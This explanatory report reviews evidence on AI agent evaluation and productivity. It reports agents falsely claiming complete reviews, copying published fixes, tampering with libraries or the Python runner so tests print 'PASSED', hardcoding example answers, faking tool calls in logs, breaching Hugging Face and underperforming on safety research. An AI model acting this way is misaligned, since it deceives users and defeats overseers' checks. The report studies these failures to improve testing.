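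Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of those runs were on the proofs, where defects were harder to find, but their admission at least warned the user that someone needed to check the rest. Agents missed defects mainly because they hadn't read the relevant material. They reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the evidence, and 1.8% when they had not.

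### Help from subagents

An agent can hand parts of a job to subagents, which work separately and report back to it. Smyth and colleagues tested the effect in another 1,200 runs with six models, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the rest:

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
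| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Share of incomplete reviews that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Requiring subagents improved the average review. Far more reviews were complete, so the total number of misleading ones fell from 276 to 183. But a user with an incomplete review was less likely to learn of the gap, which is why the last row makes subagents look harmful to honesty. That drawback was confined to the Claude models, since the GPT models misled in nearly all of their incomplete reviews with or without the requirement.

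### How common false reports are

Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their rates to all work by agents. They used long jobs and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler jobs did not reliably produce false reports. They also tested the jobs mainly on Claude Opus while developing them, which may make Claude models look worse.

In ordinary use, serious cases seem to be much rarer. The research organisation Transluce studied 8,600 real coding sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* and reported that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. This does not contradict OverclaimBench, because the 2% counts only severe cases and the sample includes sessions in which the agent may have had nothing to hide. Together, the two studies suggest that users should be most suspicious of reports on long, tedious jobs.

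Training may encourage false reports, because if a grader sees only the final report, an agent that admits a gap may score lower than one that claims to have finished. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation, but OpenAI gave a similar one for false claims by its o3 model. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench, so this training did not solve the problem.

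### Looking up the answer

Agents can also pass tests without solving the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, some of Sakana's CUDA kernels bypassed the check for correct answers. On benchmarks made from old bugs, the easiest way to cheat is to find the published fix. It may be on the web, or in the agent's copy of the project if the benchmark's creators left the later history there.

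Cursor measured how often this happens on SWE-Bench Pro. In Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an AI auditor read the logs of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at all 731 tasks without knowing which had passed. It found that 63% of the passes relied on a fix the model had looked up. The model found the fix on the web in 57% of all attempts and in the project's history in 9%, so deleting the history would have stopped only a small part of the copying.

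Jain then removed the history and blocked most of the internet. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. These figures imply that Opus 4.8 had copied answers for about 400 of the 637 tasks it passed, but lost only about 100 passes when it could no longer copy, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of the copied tasks by itself.

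Scale AI, which created SWE-Bench Pro, and Reflection AI, another AI company, found something similar. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks (68%). Copying therefore raises scores substantially, but an agent that copies a fix may still be able to find one itself.

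Copying can also exaggerate progress between models, as Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, show:

| Model | Usual setup | History and web restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max effort) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max effort) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.8 appears to be 15 points better than Opus 4.6 in the usual setup, but only six points better when neither can easily look up the answer. Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, drops from second place to last under the same restriction. Cursor had little commercial reason to publish that result, though Jain also uses the findings to promote the company's benchmark.

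Some agents seem to search for an existing fix when they notice that a bug is old. In one task, an agent tried to trigger a bug from 2019 in a copy of the program that already contained the fix. When the bug did not appear, the agent inferred that someone had fixed it and looked for the fix. A human programmer might sensibly do the same, but the resulting score is a poor guide to how the agent would handle a bug that nobody has fixed.

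DeepSWE launched during this controversy. Its creator, Datacurve, had also caught Claude Opus exploiting a benchmark loophole, according to VentureBeat. Artificial Analysis later replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE. The version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists the change without a reason, though some people have assumed the reason was copying.

Copying is also a problem during training, because rewarding a model for copying teaches it to copy more. Developers at the AI company Poolside became suspicious when a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. The model had learned to find fixes in the project history, Adams, Patankar and Martin explain in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. Poolside removed the history, then discovered that the model had other shortcuts.

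### Passing the examples

An agent can also tailor its work to the cases it knows about. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian et al., 2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents. In ten of the 25 tasks, the coding agent had to create a complete agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The coding agent received written requirements and two examples, which it could use to test its work as often as its budget allowed. *AgentSWE* then ran the finished agent on six new cases covered by the same requirements.

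In 11 of the 50 attempts at these ten tasks, the product scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, but those 11 products averaged 9.9 on the new cases. Either crashes or tailoring to the examples can cause such a gap.

Wang and colleagues traced 270 runs on new cases and found that 157 (58.1%) scored zero because the product failed a basic check, usually by crashing or running out of time. Such failures reflect poor engineering and can happen even if the coding agent never tried to exploit the examples. But the 58.1% covers far more than the 11 high scorers, so it does not show how much of the drop in their scores came from crashes.

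One of those 11 products had the answers to its two examples written into its code. The clearest evidence of tailoring comes from five other tasks, in which the coding agent had to improve an existing agent. It tailored its changes to the visible cases in 14 of 25 attempts. Two DeepSeek models, for instance, wrote special instructions for the kinds of request they had seen and used keywords to decide when to apply them. Scores on the visible cases rose by 8.1 and 59.4 points, but scores on new cases fell by about 15 points for both models.

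Wang and colleagues repeated the ten creation tasks with stricter instructions and 25 minutes per case instead of 10. The products still averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on new cases, and a third of the runs on new cases produced no valid result.

Wang and colleagues also compared 61 final reports with the records. Nine (15%) claimed that work was complete when the records showed it was unfinished or did not function. That is well below the rate on OverclaimBench, but these reports covered different work and included successful jobs. None of the coding agents was as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, and no people attempted the tasks for comparison.

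All of these problems make agents look better than they are, but agents can also look worse than they are. In November 2026, OpenAI found that one of its models had done worse on some safety research without reporting it, so a measured score is not necessarily the limit of a model's ability.

### Hiding the answers

The most direct way to stop agents from copying a published fix is to block their access to it. When CAIS ran SWE-Bench Pro, it warned that hiding the project history and blocking GitHub might not stop more powerful models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a stricter setup with no network access.

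Several findings support the stricter approach. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model with reinforcement learning, describes an audit of 66 coding sessions run after developers had removed the history. In 24 of them, the agent downloaded the project or the fix from GitHub instead. Agents can still find answers elsewhere if GitHub is blocked. One agent in Jain's study found a copy of the benchmark online with the hidden tests and the reference answers.

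Dan and colleagues let the agent connect only to the server that runs its model. Some agents then tampered with stored copies of the outside libraries their code depended on, or supplied fake versions, and neither change appeared in the code they submitted. The researchers also showed that a script could pass the tests without fixing anything if it replaced the program that runs Python with one that prints "PASSED". They now copy only the agent's code changes onto a clean machine and run the tests there.

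Engineers repaired many of the original tasks and dropped 89, leaving 642 in the revised benchmark. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of them and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. On a harder subset of 51 tasks, they solved 98.0% and 90.2%. The best agents can therefore do nearly all of this work without looking up the fix online. Clearer instructions help explain the high scores. Blocking the internet also doesn't remove answers a model learned in training, and OpenAI found that such answers were a problem on SWE-bench Verified.

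Using new problems, as DeepSWE does, prevents an agent from finding or remembering an existing fix. Keeping tasks private protects less well if they come from public projects, since the original fix may still be online.

Secrecy also makes a benchmark harder to check. Smyth and colleagues plan to share OverclaimBench's files only with approved researchers, so that future models don't learn where the defects are. Others can build similar tests from the published method, but they need permission to repeat the original.

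### Reading the logs

Cutting off the internet makes a test less realistic, because programmers often look things up. Artificial Analysis allows internet access in its version of FrontierCode and inspects the logs for cheating. A program checks for clear violations, such as opening the original pull request, and sends doubtful cases to a language model. If an agent copied the solution, its attempt scores zero.

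For Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, a language model reads the full log of every passing attempt. The model allows agents to install software and read documentation, and it also accepts an attempt in which the agent searched for the answer, failed to find it and then solved the problem.

Log checks can also show whether other protections worked. Poolside found that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to cheating through project history or web searches. It removed the history and had an automated judge and people review the results. They found no significant cheating in the final scores, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). Poolside was checking its own models, so this is weaker evidence than an outside review.

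A log is useful only if the agent cannot alter it, so testers need to record its actions where the agent cannot reach them. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to game a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their logs, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs contained clear signs of faked tool calls.

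### Automated error-checkers

Agents can now produce research faster than people can check it. A project at the University of Zurich generated 1,000 economics papers on government policies between January and April 2026, too many for its researchers to review by hand. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested whether AI could find the errors in such papers.

They first wrote CRED, a catalogue of errors that can occur in this kind of research. A paper might claim that its data came from the US Census Bureau and that its main result has a p-value of 0.02. Each claim is either true or false, so a checker can in principle verify it. The benchmark measures recall, the share of known errors that a checker finds.

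The best models found about 30% of errors in early 2025 and about five in six by February 2026. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex found 99%. The lowest price of finding half the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% recall applies to papers with a single error from the catalogue, and recall falls when a paper has several. This is a serious limitation, because AI-written papers often have more than one fault. In the 135 papers that agents wrote on questions from working scientists, three common faults alone accounted for an average of almost two faults per paper. A catalogue of errors is also unlikely to catch every failure of research judgment, such as choosing a weak test of an idea.

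A checker with high recall can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers contain an error, and a checker flags 99 of those but also flags a fifth of the 900 sound papers. It would flag 279 papers, and only about a third of them would contain an error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott studied how often reported errors were real, but they used an older model than the one that reached 99% recall.

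The checkers' confidence estimates were also unreliable, so a user cannot safely skip human review whenever a checker reports high confidence. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step correctly without detecting the change, approved the proof and claimed to have checked every line.

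## Do agents speed up software and research work as much as is claimed?

An agent can save its user time even if its work needs checking, as long as checking the work is quicker than doing it. The time saved is hard to measure because someone has to estimate how long the work would have taken without the agent. AI companies publish more figures on how much work their agents do than on how much time they save, and readers easily mistake the amount of work done for a speed-up.

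### What the companies count

In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. In August the company had said only that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

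These figures show who wrote the code and how much they wrote. An engineer who now spends the day directing agents and reading their code may finish projects much faster than before, or hardly any faster. More code is also not always better. The maintainers in METR's study rejected some of the agents' working code because it was too long.

Anthropic also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If that 26% had taken staff no time, and they had done the other 74% at their old pace, the company would have done 1.35 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.74). But people spent time supervising the work Claude led, so the real gain from this source is smaller. Claude also helps with work that people lead, which the 26% leaves out.

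OpenAI publishes a success rate instead. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it looked at research tasks that staff gave its agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that the agents completed 46% of these without help in October, up from 23% in March. The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

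Staff chose which tasks to hand over, so 46% is not the share of OpenAI's research that agents can do. The rate could rise because the agents improved or because staff learned what to give them, as may have happened with Devin's merge rate. It could also understate the agents' progress if staff have started to hand over harder tasks.

A success rate doesn't include the time people spend on instructions and checking. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and an agent completes it 46% of the time and otherwise produces nothing useful. If giving the instructions and checking the result takes half an hour, the researcher spends about 2.1 hours per task on average, including the time to redo failed tasks. That is about 1.4 times as fast as working alone. If instructions and checking take an hour and a half, the average is 3.1 hours, slightly longer than working alone.

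### More code, faster tasks and faster progress

Gains in code output, task speed and the pace of progress can differ greatly, though people often treat them as the same thing. Before a hypothetical AI company had agents, for example, a typical research project there took 40 hours of a researcher's time: 10 writing code, 10 checking it, and 20 choosing ideas, attending meetings and interpreting results.

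Agents cut the writing from 10 hours to one, and nothing else gets faster. The project now takes 31 hours instead of 40, so researchers finish projects 1.29 times as fast. The agents also write six times as much code per project, mostly extra tests and charts that the researchers barely look at. With more projects and more code in each, the company produces almost eight times as much code per week.

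The company's models improve because of better methods and larger training runs, which used to contribute equally. If research now improves methods 1.29 times as fast as before, while training runs grow at the old rate, the models improve about 1.15 times as fast, the average of 1.29 and 1.

| What the invented company measures | Gain |
|---|---|
| Speed of writing code | 10 times |
| Code produced per week | 7.7 times |
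| Speed of a whole project | 1.29 times |
| Speed at which its models improve | 1.15 times |

All four numbers are accurate, and a press release could quote any of them.

The real gains may be larger than in this example. By July 2026, Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, a collection of less polished research, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual researchers at Anthropic can do. The invented researchers in the example gain much less from a similar rise because most of their extra code is nearly worthless, and counting code cannot show whether this is also true of Anthropic's extra code.

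Agents also change which tasks people take on. A researcher might have an agent build an interactive chart in an hour that would have taken 20 hours by hand. That is a 20-fold speedup, but the researcher would never have spent 20 hours on the chart, which may be worth only an hour or two of work. METR therefore distinguishes between uplift (the gain from using AI) on old tasks, on new tasks and in the value of the work. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported median gains in value of 1.4 to 2 times, but it warned that there were reasons to doubt gains of that size.

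### A trial that developers did not want to join

Randomised trials can measure more directly whether AI speeds up tasks. METR ran one from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

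The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown it found no longer applies. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because much of the later evidence on speed-ups comes from asking people how much faster they think they are.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) published the results in February, covering more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial:

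| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

An 18% saving in time makes a developer about 1.2 times as fast. Both intervals in the second trial include zero effect. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger than these results suggest, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part told METR they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

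A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. For example, say a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of seven tasks and eight hours on each of the other three. Using AI for all ten would cut the total from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. But if the developer keeps the last three tasks out of the trial, so as not to risk doing them by hand, the trial will find a saving of only 10%.

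METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept tedious work. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not easily tell how long a task had taken. Some also said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, which a comparison of times would not measure.

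METR described the trial as only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up had grown since early 2025. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the same months, states that the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. The more cautious description fits the data better, because METR's belief in a larger speed-up relied heavily on conversations with developers.

METR listed several ways to fix the design. Higher pay and shorter trials might persuade more people to accept working without AI. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would stop them from choosing tasks to suit the rules, but even fewer people might agree to take part. If METR set the tasks itself, developers couldn't withhold any, but the tasks might not resemble their usual work.

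METR ran a pilot with fixed tasks in November 2026. People using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result reached in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6, so by this measure they worked about 1.8 times as fast with the newer model. Comparing two models avoids the recruitment problem, because nobody has to work without AI. However, it cannot show how much faster people work with either model than without AI, and a pilot is too preliminary to settle the size of the difference between the two models.

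### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Measuring how much faster progress has become requires data that only AI companies have. METR got access to some of this data for its assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, putting in as much time as about two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models.

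METR called its access to internal data unprecedented. In a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR lists measurements from different stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of AI speed-ups and its forecasts for a future model. As Lorica points out, METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, so it depended heavily on the company's records and what its employees said.

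The main public estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how quickly they had risen before:

| Estimate | Current pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
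| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made almost two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's team had some disagreements.

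The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models is a reason for caution. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case the later rise would look too steep and 1.9 would be too high. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would distort the comparison and make 1.4 too low.

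The estimate also depends on models that outsiders had not seen. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with the first Mythos model and no other change of pace. Adding Anthropic's internal models makes that explanation hard to defend, and raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9. Someone with only the public scores could therefore reasonably disagree with METR about the same period.

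Even a true doubling would apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or language model can grade. METR is uncertain how closely progress on such tasks tracks broader real-world ability, and agents have done much worse on open-ended research. Anthropic's benchmarks are also running out of questions that its best models get wrong, which makes recent progress harder to measure. Copied answers exaggerated the gap between two Claude models on one coding benchmark, and they could also inflate an index that combines many benchmarks.

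### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI agents, such as hiring, a good idea or more computing power. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other factors probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025.

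The 80% is a share of the increase in pace. If Anthropic's pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI is responsible for 80% of the difference, the pace without AI would be 1.2. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it (2 ÷ 1.2), slightly less than the doubling in the overall pace.

Most of this help still depends on people's involvement. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training models. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

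METR's doubt that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research supports the same conclusion. The assessment included an unreleased version of the model, and METR recorded its observations on 23 September, before finishing the assessment. It used the model through Anthropic's ordinary programming interface and received some information from the company. Its favourable view of the model's work on verifiable tasks relied mainly on a version of the NanoGPT training contest, together with a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR now refers readers to the later assessment for a broader view because it drew on much more internal information.

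### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic removed most of METR's key evidence, arguing that the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Readers can check some of the reasoning about AECI, but not METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. They also cannot check METR's finding that no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, seemed likely to stop progress from accelerating further. This is arguably the assessment's most worrying finding, and it depends on an analysis that Anthropic removed.

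Publishing the evidence might not have settled these questions. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. But outside experts could at least have argued for a different interpretation.

Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, partway through the work and before METR had reached a conclusion. The check would not have changed the 1.9 figure, but the cancellation shows that the company could decide what METR examined after the work had begun.

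METR disclosed two other reasons for caution. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before the work, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's contribution. METR also criticised redactions, while acknowledging that doing so could lose it access to companies in future. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking seems unlikely to explain the result.

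### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's public estimate was lower. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version's central estimate as just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote in the private version that it was plausible that the overall factor was above two.

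METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two". The criticism is fair, because a reader of the public version could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3. Measurements of this kind also cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2, since the 95% interval around METR's own estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

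Anthropic's statement described how much AI was speeding up its research, while METR's later headline figure described the total change in pace, whatever the cause. As the calculation with 80% shows, AI's contribution could be below a factor of two even if the total pace has doubled, so Anthropic's sentence may have been literally true. According to Chan and Huamani, METR still concluded that the public document understated the acceleration overall.

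The number two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a model's progress counts as "dramatically accelerated" when two conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, not to more computing power or other inputs.

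METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

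METR had already raised a related objection in its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report. It said the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. The autumn assessment suggests that such a speedup has happened.

### What a doubling would require of researchers

The invented company turned a large gain in coding speed into a small gain in progress. Cotra reasons in the other direction. If AI has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two. The argument has three steps:

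1. **From progress to better methods.** Models improve through larger training runs and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress and training runs still grow at the old rate. For the total to go from 1 to 2, the contribution from methods has to go from 0.5 to 1.5, so methods must improve three times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.
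2. **From better methods to researchers' work.** Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that both matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to √(work × computing power). With no extra computing power, tripling the rate takes nine times as much work, and doubling it takes four times as much.
3. **From the first months to now.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. The speed-up has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for the current figure is ten.

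A tenfold speedup means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in one, including the thinking and reading. This is different from giving each researcher nine new colleagues, since larger teams waste time on coordination. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times from internal models, which is surprisingly close to tenfold.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In METR's first trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and METR raised the same problem with surveys when it reviewed Anthropic's February report. Cotra's figure is also very sensitive to the starting estimate. If Anthropic's pace has risen by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, methods need to improve only 1.8 times as fast in the first step, and the second step gives a speed-up of about 3.2 instead of nine.

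When Anthropic appeared to endorse a fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a gain of that size very unlikely. On one natural reading, such a gain means Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether if its technical staff could work four times as fast, in meetings as well as in coding. METR's later assessment makes large gains more believable, but it does not measure how much faster individual researchers work.

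METR's developer trial found a gain of at most about 1.2 times, but that does not refute Cotra's estimate. The developers used tools from late 2025 to maintain open-source projects, and those who expected the most from AI were the least likely to take part. Researchers at AI companies have newer models, some of them unreleased, and far more money to spend on running them. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

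## How does success in a test compare with reliable work in deployment?

Reliability matters most when an agent works unsupervised. Most test scores don't measure it, because they average over many tasks and often include only one attempt at each.

### Five tries at the same task

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success each time it tries a task, and the tries are independent. In five tries, it has about a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.2⁵) and about a 33% chance of succeeding every time (0.8⁵). A developer could accurately advertise the agent with either number. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k tries pass@k, and the chance that all k tries succeed pass^k.

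Pass@k is more useful when there is a way to identify the successful attempt, such as a proof checker in mathematics. Pass^k is more useful when an agent repeats the same kind of job and nobody checks the results, as when it issues refunds.

Real tries are rarely independent, because whatever caused one failure is often still there the next time. If the instructions leave out a necessary detail, or the model misunderstands a software library, the agent will probably fail again in the same way. Two agents with the same average score can therefore behave very differently:

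| Agent | Average score | Tasks solved at least once in five tries | Tasks solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an 80% chance at every task | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Always solves four tasks in five and never solves the fifth | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Real agents usually fall somewhere between the two. In September 2026, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) published results for 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%) and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. If each task had three runs, the model failed one task all three times and one or two others at least once, so it solved 18 or 19 tasks every time.

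If the model had an independent 92% chance of success on each run, it would have solved only about 16 tasks on all three runs, and it would have had about a 1% chance of failing at least one task all three times. So the model was more dependable on most tasks than its average suggests, but retrying did not help with the task it could not do.

### Measuring reliability directly

Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton group that found reliability lagging behind capability, designed measures that can tell such agents apart. They tried to keep the measures separate from how often an agent succeeds:

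- **Consistency.** The agent tries each task five times. If p is the share of tries that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)². Five successes score 1, and so do five failures, while four successes out of five score 0.36. The overall consistency score also counts whether the agent takes similar steps each time and uses similar amounts of time and money.
- **Robustness.** The researchers reword the instructions, make tools fail with a probability of 20%, or change details such as date formats. The score is the agent's success rate under the new conditions divided by its usual success rate, with a maximum of 1.
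- **Predictability.** After each task, the agent states its confidence, c, as a number from 0 to 1. The score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Predictability combines calibration and discrimination. An agent that always states 80% confidence and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.84, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which jobs to check. To score 1, an agent would also need discrimination, which means stating higher confidence when it has succeeded than when it has failed.

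The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, which tests general assistants on jobs such as finding facts on the web, and 26 airline customer-service cases from τ-bench. τ-bench originally had 50 such cases, but other researchers had found errors in 24.

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose moderately on the customer-service cases and hardly at all on GAIA. Consistency remained low, and agents that could solve a task often succeeded on some runs and failed on others. They tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

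Most models coped well with broken tools and changed formats. Reworded instructions caused more trouble, although the newest models handled them somewhat better. This weakness is strange because a person who can work around a broken tool would hardly be confused by "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on the customer-service cases but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A user can therefore put more trust in an agent's estimate of its overall success rate, but not necessarily in its confidence about a particular answer.

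These findings should be applied to software and research agents with some caution. Neither benchmark contains long programming or research projects, and Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold per benchmark. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. An agent that succeeded every time would also be perfectly consistent, so large enough gains in capability would solve part of the problem.

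### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a first attempt, in February, to test agents on jobs that its staff do. Researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks, and none produced work that Ho would use.

The larger test in October gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would, and one attempt at each task with no human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of Epoch's requirements for employees.

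Meeting 65% of the requirements may be worth much less than doing 65% of the work, as one of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. Hong and colleagues report that it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who relied on that finding would have been misled, however good the rest of the work was.

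In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart with too much information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

Epoch had already removed another task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing the task made the overall result look a little worse for AI, because the tasks that models still failed stayed in the test.

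For the next round, in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported an average of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models fully met the employee standard on any task, including the research and design tasks, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a good reason not to rely on them to check the work.

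The rise from 65% to 82% between two versions of Fable is large, though some of it may be luck, since the October average comes from one attempt at each of 11 tasks. It still makes Ho's February forecasts look cautious. Ho gave agents a 5% to 10% chance of doing each of the three original tasks by the end of 2026.

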